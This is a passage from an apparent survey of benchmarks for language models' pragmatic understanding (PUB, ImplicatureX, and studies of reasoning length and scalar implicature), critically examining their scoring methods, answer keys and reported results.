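GRICE's recovery items already had four options and needed little conversion, so PUB keeps their easy distractors. For the task on words such as "there", Sravanthi and colleagues used a hand-made list of such words to filter GRICE's yes-or-no questions.

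### Two ways to get an answer, and a check on order

Sravanthi and colleagues put the questions to the models in two ways. In *multiple-choice prompting*, the model sees the lettered options and answers with a letter. In *cloze prompting*, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, much as on LUDWIG, and take the most probable option as its answer.

Long options would nearly always lose this contest, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole. The researchers therefore normalise by length. For an option with words *a*₁ to *a*ₙ after a prompt *c*, the usual score is the average log-probability per word (strictly, per *token*, the word or word fragment that a model processes as a unit):

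score = (1/*n*) × [log P(*a*₁ | *c*) + log P(*a*₂ | *c*, *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *c*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)]

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can overcorrect for length. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10, then "subject" 0.05, "to" 0.95 and "conditions" 0.50. "Yes" alone is about 40 times as probable as "Yes, subject to conditions", but its average log-probability is −2.3, against −1.5 for the longer option. The longer option therefore scores higher, partly because "to" is almost certain after "subject". For one Circa item, Llama 2 read the reply about the French restaurant as a conditional yes. Sravanthi and colleagues attribute this to the model mistaking extra information for a condition, but if the answer came from cloze prompting, the scoring method could also have produced it.

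A different weakness of multiple-choice prompting is that a model may choose an option for its letter rather than its content. Sravanthi and colleagues measured this with the *proportion of plurality agreement*, a statistic from Robinson and Wingate (2023).

1. Show the model the same question with its options in every possible order. Four options give 24 orders.
2. Record which answer the model picks each time, whatever its letter.
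3. Find the answer it picked most often and divide that count by the number of orders.

A model that picks the same answer in every order of the options scores 100% for consistency, even if the answer is wrong. A model that always chooses option A scores 25% with four options, because each answer comes first in a quarter of the orders. Averaged over the GRICE recovery, presupposition and metonymy tasks, models without instruction tuning became more consistent when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Instruction-tuned models did not, which matches the finding on LUDWIG that solved examples mostly teach the answer format.

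### The 2024 results

The original study tested nine models, all now outdated. They were Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5 (both with 11 billion parameters), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, each with and without chat tuning.

Sravanthi and colleagues tested each open model on every task four times, using both prompting methods with either no solved examples or three, and reported the best of the four results for each task. They tested GPT-3.5 only on the multiple-choice version. Picking the best result after seeing the scores inflates every model's results, especially those of models whose scores vary most with the format.

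The human scores come from three graduates of a technical university that teaches in English. All three saw the same prompt as the models and answered the same 100 items per task, for a total of 4,200 judgements. Sravanthi and colleagues describe the scores as those of ordinary people, not experts. With 100 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points.

The models did about equally well on implicature and reference but worse on presupposition, where people beat the best model by about 15 points on average. The models' scores also varied more than people's across tasks built from the same sentences.

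| Comparison | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm instead of agreement (Fig-QA) | About 13 points lower | About the same |
| Contrastive instead of helpful hint (FLUTE) | About 20 to 25 points lower | 1 point apart |

The 13-point figure is for models with more than 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 typically erred on these tasks by mistaking sincere figurative agreement for sarcasm, as in the book and jog examples. It usually recognised sarcastic replies, but a model that labelled all figurative agreement as sarcastic would show the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that it can detect sarcasm.

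Llama 2 did better than people on metonymy, probably because its training data covered references that the three graduates did not know. It still got some easy questions wrong. For "The chisel sculpted the masterpiece", it answered that "chisel" meant the blade.

Sravanthi and colleagues argue from the metonymy result that the models lacked pragmatic ability rather than world knowledge. Metonymy requires world knowledge and the GRICE questions about "there" do not, yet the models did no better on the GRICE questions. This argument assumes that the GRICE questions test little besides pragmatics, but they also require the model to keep track of who was where and who moved what, and some of GRICE's pronouns are ambiguous.

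### Tuning and size

Sravanthi and colleagues conclude that tuning helps small models much more than large ones. Flan-T5 came close to human scores on many tasks and did much better than T5, which has the same size and architecture. Among the Llama 2 models, the chat versions were slightly ahead on most tasks, but their advantage shrank as the models grew, and the largest pair scored about the same.

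The two families differ in more than size. Flan-T5's developers tuned it on a large collection of language tasks that included NLI, the format of two PUB tasks, whereas Meta tuned Llama 2 for conversation. The largest gain came from an 11-billion-parameter model rather than the smallest Llama, which has 7 billion, so the kind of tuning probably mattered as well. The best-of-four scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit of tuning for large models, since an untuned model that fails in one format can succeed in another. On LUDWIG, where Ruis and colleagues averaged over templates instead of picking the best, tuning improved Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model by ten points when the tuned and untuned versions both saw five examples.

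The 2026 comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues covers more models. They fitted a regression to the scores of 48 open models on 38 data sets, 16 of them on pragmatics, including PUB tasks, and 22 on reasoning about beliefs and other mental states. Tuning raised scores by 0.11 on the regression's scale. Scores rose by 0.26 from models of up to 8 billion parameters to those of up to 32 billion, and by another 0.20 at the next step, to 72 billion. Size therefore had a larger effect than tuning, but the pooled figures do not show whether this holds for PUB's tasks alone.

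### The hint experiment

Three PUB tasks ask the same kind of question about FLUTE's figurative sentences and differ only in the hint. One sentence is "The ex-slave tasted freedom shortly before she died." The correct reading is that she was free for a short time, and the incorrect one is that she died just before she could be free.

- With no hint, the model picks between the two readings.
- With a helpful hint, it also sees FLUTE's explanation of why the right reading fits.
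- With a contrastive hint, it sees an explanation of the wrong reading and of why it does not fit. For this sentence, the hint explains that to taste something is to experience it, while to die before getting something is never to experience it.

Llama 2 chose the wrong reading after the contrastive hint, although the first half of the hint practically states the right one. The second half and the wrong option both mention dying before getting something.

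Sravanthi and colleagues suspected that the models were matching words, because helpful hints share more wording with the right answer. Results from Sun and colleagues support this. They tested *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For the FLUTE tasks, they embedded the question together with any hint, embedded each option separately, and took the closer option as the answer. They also ran a baseline that records only which words a text contains.

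| Method | No hint | Helpful hint | Contrastive hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 50.4% | 74.7% | 32.7% |
| S-BERT (23 million parameters) | 59.9% | 78.6% | 39.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 83.9% | 91.8% | 58.4% |
| Linq-Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 88.6% | 94.5% | 61.4% |

A word-counting method cannot interpret a metaphor, and without a hint it scores no better than chance. With the helpful hint it scores 74.7%, so the hint nearly gives away the answer. With the contrastive hint it scores well below chance, because the hint repeats the wording of the wrong option.

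The 20-point difference in the original study therefore combines a gain from the helpful hint with a loss from the contrastive one, and only the loss measures how easily a model is distracted. In the embedding models, the loss is larger. Linq-Mistral gained 6 points from the helpful hint and lost 27 to the contrastive one. But these models cannot act on a phrase like "which does not fit", so their losses are probably larger than those of a model that can follow an argument.

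People's one-point difference has a simple explanation. Someone who already understands "tasted freedom" doesn't need the hint and can ignore it.

### How well people matched the answer key

Sravanthi and colleagues also measured how closely the three graduates' answers followed the answer key, and how closely they followed those of Llama 2 70B without chat tuning. They used the phi coefficient (φ), which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", it is

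φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

Here *a* and *d* count the items on which the two sides agree on yes and on no, and *b* and *c* count the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose each answer is right for 100 of 200 items. If people get 97 of each right, φ is (97 × 97 − 3 × 3) / 10,000 = 0.94. If they get 70 of each right, φ is 0.40. φ also generalizes to more than two answers.

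The table lists these coefficients next to the accuracy of the word-count baseline. For every task in the table except agreement, Sun and colleagues used a standard procedure, training a simple classifier on labelled examples, so the baseline could learn which words go with which answer. For agreement, they trained no classifier and judged each item by how similar its two texts were.

| Task | φ, people and key | φ, people and Llama 2 | Word counts | Random |
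|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect reply (Circa) | 0.829 | 0.749 | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| Meaning of indirect reply (Circa) | 0.681 | 0.421 | 69.4% | 49.2% |
| The same, meaning written out (CircaPlus) | 0.754 | 0.550 | 78.2% | 52.9% |
| Agreement (Fig-QA) | 0.901 | 0.515 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Sarcasm (Fig-QA) | 0.940 | 0.340 | 12.5% | 51.0% |
| Scalar implicature (IMPPRES) | 0.402 | 0.374 | 86.0% | 62.9% |
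| Presupposition (IMPPRES, NOPE) | 0.565 | 0.269 | 66.9% | 36.4% |
| Assumptions (DialogAssumptions) | 0.350 | 0.327 | 83.6% | 71.7% |
| Words like "there" (GRICE) | 0.685 | 0.544 | 64.5% | 56.0% |

People matched the answer key almost perfectly on sarcasm but poorly on scalar implicature. The most likely cause is the scalar key, which treats "all" as contradicting "some" and so marks people wrong if they read "some" literally as "at least one". Carelessness is unlikely, since the same three people answered both tasks. The NLI format may have confused them, because they had no training in what "neutral" means, but they did better on the presupposition task, which has the same format.

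The word-count results support the same conclusion. A classifier with no information about speakers reproduced 86.0% of the scalar key, because templates tie particular words to particular labels. A program can learn the rule behind the key, but the three readers did not follow it. Sun and colleagues found that nine of the 14 embedding models they tested scored below the word-count classifier on this task. They attribute this to a weakness in the embeddings, but it could equally mean that the task depends on exact wording, which embeddings blur.

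A low score on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot draw scalar implicatures. Llama 2's answers matched people's answers about as well (0.374) as the answer key did (0.402). Sravanthi and colleagues nevertheless cite the models' low NLI scores as evidence that they fail to make pragmatic inferences.

DialogAssumptions has the same problem. In one conversation, a hotel guest demands another room and a refund because he is "knee-deep in cockroaches", and the model must judge the assumption that the room is unhygienic. Llama 2 answered "invalid", which Sravanthi and colleagues count as an obvious mistake. But the guest is complaining about bad hygiene, not taking it for granted. The assumption follows from his words but fails the projection test for presuppositions, because "Are you knee-deep in cockroaches?" does not presuppose that the room is dirty. A model that knew the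 linguistic definition could therefore reasonably reject it. "Valid" is also vague enough for people to disagree about, which may be why φ was only 0.350.

The unbalanced answer key makes the problem worse. Nine of the 14 embedding models scored exactly 85.2% on this task, as they would if they had all learned to always give the more common answer.

The two Fig-QA tasks hold up best as tests, because people agreed with the answer key and word counts did not help in choosing answers. The word-count baseline scored 12.5% on sarcasm, far below chance, probably because of how the items pair up. The same statement can appear once with a sincere reply and once with a sarcastic reply in nearly the same words, so a classifier that relies on resemblance picks the other item's answer. Llama 2's agreement with people was also lowest on these items relative to people's agreement with the key (0.340 against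 0.940), so the gap here is much more likely to be a real difference in understanding.

Models and people with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On the Circa items with the meaning written out, Llama 2 and people scored about the same, but φ between their answers was only 0.550, compared with 0.754 between people's answers and the key. Llama 2 tended to mistake a yes for a no.

### Runs from 2025 and 2026

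Among the embedding models, Linq-Mistral, the best on implicature and presupposition, scored 99.6% on telling direct from indirect replies and 96.2% on scalar implicature. Spelling out the implied meaning of Circa's replies raised the word-count baseline's score by 8.8 points but did not help Linq-Mistral, which scored 89.3% without it and 88.6% with it. The best score on GRICE's four-way recovery task was only 56.0%, from the smaller of two OpenAI models, whereas a memory network trained on GRICE's own dialogues scored 97.3% in 2021. The wrong options mention the same people, fruit and rooms as the right one, so similarity does little to distinguish them from it.

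Two other studies used PUB to test whether reasoning about implicature carries over to other phenomena. *Understand the Implication* (2025), from PUB's first author, describes models trained to reason about implied answers and tested on material absent from that training, including PUB's presupposition and reference tasks, Fig-QA, FLUTE, IMPPRES and LUDWIG. The mean improvement was 16.1%. An average over sets with such different chance levels is hard to interpret, and several sets share a question format, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

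Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for a shared ability by comparing models instead of training them. Across their 48 models, average accuracy on the pragmatics tasks correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on tasks about beliefs and other mental states. Accuracy on those tasks also predicted the pragmatics scores better than accuracy on grammar or ordinary NLI did. This fits the idea that both draw on one ability to reason about minds, but larger models tend to be better at everything, and the correlation could partly reflect that.

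Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models on PUB items in *AwarenessBench*, a September 2026 test of cognitive abilities. They took items from PUB and from DiPlomat, the set of radio interviews, removed those with ambiguous or wrong answers, and then dropped every item that GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model had all solved. That left 150 PUB items and 90 from DiPlomat, with a random baseline of 30.6%. They ran 18 models, none released after 2025. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50% on all 15 abilities in the test, including pragmatic reasoning.

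These scores are not comparable with the 2024 scores, because the filter kept only items that at least one of the three models had missed. This makes the test harder by design, especially for DeepSeek-V3, which was one of the three filtering models and also one of the 18 models tested. The filter also raises the share of any faulty items that survived the first check, since a capable model is more likely to "miss" an item when the answer key is wrong.

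Thirty-six people, in equal groups of engineers, PhD students and high-school students, answered a smaller version of the test. On the four social abilities together, which include pragmatic reasoning, the median model beat the best group by 26.9%. The smaller version has 153 questions, or roughly a dozen per ability, which is too few to compare people and models on pragmatic reasoning alone.

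## ImplicatureX: implicatures drawn and withdrawn

PUB and the sets it draws on check whether a model finds an implicature, but not whether the model gives it up when the speaker takes it back. This matters because an implicature, unlike an entailment, can be withdrawn. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) quotes Grice's test, under which an implicature can be cancelled in two ways. A speaker cancels it explicitly by adding a clause such as "but I do not mean to imply that". Context cancels it when the same words, spoken in another situation, would not suggest it. In Walczak's example, a driver who has run out of petrol hears, "There is a garage round the corner," and concludes that the garage is open and sells petrol. The speaker can add "But it's closed" without contradiction, and a listener who only wanted to find a garage would never have drawn the conclusion.

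Suppose a model concludes "not all" from "some" and keeps that conclusion after the speaker adds "in fact, all of them". Either it treats "not all" as part of what "some" means, or it ignored the second sentence. Its first answer was right, but it relied on a fixed link between two phrases rather than on what the speaker meant. A model may also become less confident after the second sentence without ever having drawn the implicature, in which case it had nothing to withdraw. A fair test has to check both whether the model draws the implicature and whether it then withdraws it, much as the projection filter in IMPPRES combined two checks.

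Adding a denial to a sentence may fail to cancel its implicature, so people need to judge each test item. Matthew Weiner described a crowded train on which Alice sprawls across two seats. Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. If she adds that she doesn't mean Alice should move, she's just curious, the hint gets ruder. Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, accepts the case and weakens Grice's claim that implicatures can be cancelled, requiring only that each be cancellable in some context. Had Sarah been testing a device that pins people to their seats, the same added words would have worked. Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, replies that Weiner's cases do not threaten Grice's claim, and Akerman argues in *Infelicitous Cancellation*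 that a cancellation can succeed even when the result sounds odd.

### The 271 items

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ImplicatureX, the first data set of implicatures paired with cancellations. The data set has four kinds of item.

| Kind | Items | Source | Utterance | Implicature | Cancelling sentence |
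|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 46 | Recorded telephone calls | Some places nail them for tax. | Not all places do. | I think they all do that now. |
| Discourse | 31 | *Wall Street Journal* | Strains have been developed to age as gracefully as Granny apples. | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples. | Flaws in the experiments now cast doubt on this. |
| Written dialogue | 144 | Earlier test sets | I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. | You can help by buying drinks. | Though they must have done it by now. |
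| Natural dialogue | 50 | Recorded telephone calls | We're close to the golf course. | They play golf near home. | Unfortunately the house is taking up time. |

The written dialogues include items from George and Mamidi's dataset, the source of LUDWIG, and from Circa. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues wrote the cancellations for these dialogues and for the scalar items. In the natural dialogues, one of the two people on the call says the cancelling sentence.

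The discourse category least resembles the implicatures in earlier sections. In the apple example, the reader gets the conclusion almost directly from the words, and the cancelling sentence is evidence against that conclusion but does not change what the writer suggested.

Two trained linguists judged a shared batch of items. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether the implicature was plausible and in 86% on whether the cancellation worked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 and 0.32 respectively, because nearly all the answers were "yes", which makes chance agreement high. One of the linguists judged the remaining batches alone, so most of the data set depends on one expert's judgment. The two rounds led to 18 new implicatures, 27 new cancellations and the removal of seven items.

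Ninety crowd workers then rated how likely each implicature was, from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Half the items in each worker's batch included the cancelling sentence, and no worker saw the same implicature twice.

### One item, three scores

The model receives an instruction, an utterance and a proposed interpretation, and must label the interpretation true or false. In the tax example, the utterance is a transcript, "and some places, they, they, they really nail them for tax", and the interpretation is "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax." Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then add "i think they all do that now" to the utterance and repeat the question.

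Let *p*₁ be the probability the model gives to "true" the first time and *p*₂ the probability it gives the second time. "True" and "false" are the only options, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The three scores are the shares of items that meet these conditions:

- **Recognition:** *p*₁ > 0.5
- **Cancellation:** *p*₂ < *p*₁
- **Belief update:** both of the above

The invented values below show what each condition lets through.

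| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Recognition | Cancellation | What the model has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Pass | Pass | Drawn the implicature and dropped it |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | Pass | Pass | Drawn it and kept it, slightly less firmly |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Fail | Pass | Never drawn it |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | Pass | Fail | Drawn it and ignored or misread the cancellation |

Any fall in probability, however small, counts as a cancellation, so a model whose probabilities moved at random would pass about half the time. Qwen3-0.6B recognised none of the 271 implicatures but passed 74.2% of the discourse cancellations, so the cancellation score means little on its own.

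The human scores were calculated differently. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared each rating with that worker's own average, and counted an implicature as recognised if its ratings were above average overall. Half of each worker's items had cancelled implicatures, which people rated low, so an uncancelled one did not need a high rating to be above average. The training examples also told workers to try again if they rated an uncancelled implicature as unlikely or a cancelled one as likely. Both the scoring and the training probably raise the human scores.

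### Scores by kind of implicature

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the latter from March 2026. The table gives scores for people and for three of the stronger models.

| Kind | Score | People | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B, thinking | GPT-5.4, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Recognition | 100% | 95.7% | 93.5% | 82.6% |
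| | Cancellation | 100% | 76.1% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| | Both | 100% | 71.7% | 91.3% | 80.4% |
| Discourse | Recognition | 90.3% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 83.9% |
| | Cancellation | 90.3% | 67.7% | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| | Both | 90.3% | 61.3% | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| Written dialogue | Recognition | 91.0% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| | Cancellation | 97.2% | 81.2% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| | Both | 90.3% | 66.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
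| Natural dialogue | Recognition | 78.0% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| | Cancellation | 92.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| | Both | 72.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The models score close to people on discourse items but well below them on natural dialogue. With 50 natural items, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a score of 42% is clearly below people's 78% but not clearly below the 50% expected from guessing.

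Most of the shortfall on natural dialogue comes from models failing to recognize the implicatures. Qwen3-32B accepted 21 of the 50 and lowered its probability for 20 of them after the cancellation, while people accepted 39 and lowered their ratings for 36. Llama-3.3-70B is an exception because it accepted 30 but lowered its probability for only 18.

GPT-5.4's 36% on natural cancellations may be too low. OpenAI's models gave no usable probabilities, so Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share of "true" answers instead. If GPT-5.4 answered "false" all ten times before the cancellation, that share was already zero and could not fall, so the item counted as a failure.

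The same weakness affects the comparison that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues use to argue that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. They replaced the cancelling sentence with either an irrelevant one or one that supports the implicature. On natural dialogue, GPT-5.4 with thinking passed 96% of the irrelevant items but only 32% of the supporting ones. A model passes an irrelevant item if its probability stays on the same side of 0.5, but to pass a supporting item its probability must rise. Qwen3-0.6B, which rejected every implicature, therefore scored 100% on the irrelevant items.

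When the second sentence explicitly denied the implicature, Qwen3-32B's cancellation score on natural dialogue rose only from 84% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's from 36% to 50%. Part of the difficulty may therefore lie in interpreting negation, or in the scoring, rather than in spotting an indirect cancellation.

### What the models accept without the conversation

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also asked the models whether the implicature was true as far as they knew, without showing them the utterance or its context. If a model still accepts the implicature, its recognition score depends little on the conversation.

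| Model | Conversation | Scalar | Discourse | Written | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Included | 95.7% | 93.5% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| | Removed | 100% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | Included | 93.5% | 90.3% | 77.1% | 42.0% |
| | Removed | 95.7% | 54.8% | 75.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | Included | 82.6% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 44.0% |
| | Removed | 95.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% |

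The scalar recognition scores provide almost no evidence of inference. "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is plausible from world knowledge alone, and all three models accepted such sentences more often without the utterance than with it. The control also changes the ranking on dialogue. Llama-3.3-70B has the highest recognition score on natural dialogue, but it accepted slightly more of the implicatures without the dialogue. GPT-5.4's acceptance rose by 24 points on natural dialogue and by 36 on written dialogue when the conversation was included, so it was using what the speakers said.

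The same problem is worse in the smallest models. Google's Gemma-3-4B recognised 70% of the natural implicatures, more than any of the three models above, but it accepted 92% of them when it was given no conversation.

### Thinking longer about "some" and "or"

In these results, thinking mode lowered scalar recognition from 100% to 80.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 89.1% to 82.6% in GPT-5.4, but raised scalar cancellation in both. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues reran ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B without the original test's 512-token limit on thinking.

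| Thinking by Qwen3-8B | Scalar items recognised | Scalar items cancelled | Natural dialogue recognised | Natural dialogue cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 46.4% | 36.0% | 76.0% |
| Up to 512 tokens | 89.9% | 85.5% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Unlimited | 65.2% | 94.2% | 38.7% | 85.3% |

The rise in cancellation is less impressive than it looks. With unlimited thinking, the cancellation score is 29 points higher than the recognition score, so at least 29% of the cases count as cancelled although the model had not first accepted the implicature. The starting point is also doubtful, since Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues measured 82.6% for the same model without thinking, against 46.4% in the rerun. This may be because they counted any drop in probability, while Kou and colleagues may have scored the answers the model chose. Both studies found the fall in recognition.

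Kou and colleagues' main experiment tested two accounts of how people draw implicatures. On the *effort account*, going from "some" to "not all" takes mental work, so a model that thinks longer should draw this implicature more often. On the *default-and-cancel account*, the listener infers "not all" automatically, then drops it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. If models use their thinking for that check, those that think longer should draw the implicature less often.

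To change only the amount of thinking, they used models with a built-in control for it. Qwen3 has a switch that turns thinking off by adding an empty reasoning block and changes nothing else, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have effort levels. For models that always think, they forced an empty block, which did not appear in those models' training. The items came from IMPPRES, where a pair with "some" in the premise and "not all" in the hypothesis is neutral under the logical label and entailment under the pragmatic one. The table gives the change in the share of pragmatic answers, in percentage points, from the least thinking to the most.

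| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −50.0 | −39.4 |
| Magistral-Small | +9.0 | +20.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5* | −20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +16.7 | +7.2* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

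Ten of the 40 open models were exceptions to the shift towards literal readings. Four moved the opposite way, one shifted only with yes-or-no answers, and five did not change significantly. The open models' figures come from only 26 to 33 items per word, but the drops in the Qwen3 models remained when Kou and colleagues used 300. Qwen3-8B also showed a drop on machine-translated German and Chinese versions.

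### Cutting the reasoning short

To find where the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut a model's own reasoning short at a series of points and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-8B read "some" pragmatically on 35.8% of the items with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% after the full reasoning text. The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel", in which the model first answers in line with the implicature and later against it. In 67.4% of the Qwen3-8B texts on "some", at least one early cut led to a pragmatic answer, but the full text led to a literal one. In another 31.4%, every answer was literal.

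Not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning showed only the later fall, and Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level. The 67.4% figure is also generous, because a single pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough to count. Kou and colleagues treat the cuts as an intervention rather than a view of what the model had privately concluded, since forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning puts it in an unusual position.

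Phrases such as "technically" came before the switch to the literal reading in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B texts that switched, although they had been predicted to mark it.

One published reasoning text suggests that some of the literal answers are right. The speaker says, "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model is asked whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. Qwen3 reasons that if all of them do, some of them do, and answers no. This is the debatable IMPPRES pair, in which nobody has uttered the weaker word, and the model's answer is sensible. Two of the six target pairs in each IMPPRES group have the stronger word in the premise, so if Kou and colleagues kept those proportions, a third of their items are of this sort. These items cannot explain the whole effect, because a fall to 1.1% means that the model also stopped drawing implicatures on the clear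 items. But pooled figures can hide opposite effects. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered pragmatic readings by 59.7 points when both sentences contained a negation and raised them by 56.2 points when only the first did.

The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Kou and colleagues started the reasoning block with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. In Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" from 1.3% to 44.9%, above the 39.7% without thinking. A neutral sentence of the same length raised it only to 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intent raised the rate from 0% to 12.8%, still well below the 29.5% without thinking.

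Training also changes how often a model draws the implicature in the first place. OLMo-3-7B read "some" pragmatically on 75.6% of items before any tuning and on 39.7% after fine-tuning on sample reasoning. That same stage raised its LUDWIG score by nearly ten points. In Tülu-3, the pragmatic rate fell later, during preference tuning.

### Flipping the question and removing the utterance

"Yes" is always the pragmatic answer in the main yes-or-no prompt, so a model that merely answers "yes" more often when it thinks longer will look more pragmatic, and one that answers "no" more often will look more literal. Kou and colleagues used two controls to detect this.

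The flipped question, after "Some guys were cooking", was whether it was still left open that not all of them were. The pragmatic answer is then "no". A real change in interpretation should move the share of pragmatic answers in the same direction for both questions, while a drift towards "yes" should raise it for the original question and lower it for the flipped one.

ImplicatureX deleted the speaker's sentence and measured how often the model still answered "yes". The model then had nothing to interpret, so a rise in "yes" answers could only be a bias.

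The results below are changes in percentage points from the least thinking to the most. They pool "some", "or" and modal verbs, so they differ a little from the figures for single words. They also include the three-way choice, which has no "yes" or "no" answer for a model to favour.

| Model | Pragmatic, original question | Pragmatic, flipped question | "Yes" without the utterance | Pragmatic, three-way choice |
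|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4* | +26.9 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | +7.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | +3.9* | −1.3* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

GPT-5's move towards the literal reading is convincing, because its growing tendency to say "yes" should have pushed its score towards the pragmatic reading. Much of Sonnet's apparent gain came from a similar drift towards "yes", and in the three-way choice it became more literal. Opus moved slightly towards the pragmatic reading under both questions. Magistral-Small's rise was also mostly a drift towards "yes", since its pragmatic share fell by 52.9 points when the question was flipped. Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 only with the original question, so its rise could have the same cause.

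The Qwen3-8B results in the ImplicatureX rerun need the same caution. Thinking lowered the model's pragmatic share on the original question but raised it by 22.7 points on the flipped one, and the model answered "no" more often in both cases. The three-way choice is better evidence that it became more literal, since the pragmatic share for "some" fell by 34.0 points there.

### Whether the literal answer is an error

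"Some boys play" is true even if all of them play, so a model that does not infer "not all" has made no logical error. ImplicatureX still counts the literal answer as a failure, so it describes this behaviour in Qwen3-8B as a loss of accuracy. Kou and colleagues do not count it as a failure, and describe the same behaviour as a change of interpretation.

The argument for calling it an error is based on what speakers normally mean. People rated the implicature above their average on all 46 scalar items in ImplicatureX, although they differ in how readily they draw such inferences. In an example from Kou and colleagues, a user tells an assistant that some of the tests failed, and the assistant still allows that all of them may have failed. If the user had seen all the results, the assistant has misunderstood.

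If the user had not seen them all, the assistant would be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, context cancels the implicature when the speaker is obviously ignorant of further facts, but IMPPRES sentences don't indicate what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that do. A panel of annotators checked 24 of them, and in every one found "some" misleading when the speaker had examined every object and acceptable when the speaker had not. Most models barely distinguished the two situations. Qwen3-32B's readings differed by 4.2 points with thinking on. gpt-oss-120b did far better, with a gap of 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort.

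This is stronger evidence of failure than the literal readings. A careful listener may reasonably not infer "not all" from a sentence without context, but should infer it once they know the speaker has checked.

The wording of the question also matters. In ImplicatureX, the model must say whether an interpretation is "true or false", which encourages it to check the facts. This makes a literal answer easier to justify than under Kou and colleagues' main prompt, where the model must say what the speaker believes.

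### Why thinking helps on LUDWIG

Longer thinking had the opposite effect on indirect replies. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LUDWIG with the original prompts.

| Solved examples in the prompt | No thinking | Up to 512 tokens | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 30 | 67.6% | 78.1% | 78.7% |

Thinking recovered most of the points that the model lost when it saw solved examples. Without examples, thinking added only two to four points, near the smallest difference that 600 items can detect. On a sample of 95 LUDWIG items, thinking raised the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL by 26.3 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 0.4. The gains are steadier on other test sets that depend on context. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on Circa and by 10.7 on Fig-QA.

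The likely reason is that a literal check gives an immediate answer for "some", since "all" is compatible with "some" and so "not all" does not follow. It gives no answer for a reply such as "I wore gloves" to "Did you leave fingerprints?", because the words mean neither yes nor no. The model then has to find the fact that connects gloves with fingerprints, and longer reasoning gives it room to do so. This explanation fits the chain-of-thought gains of 2023, which came mostly on particularised implicatures.

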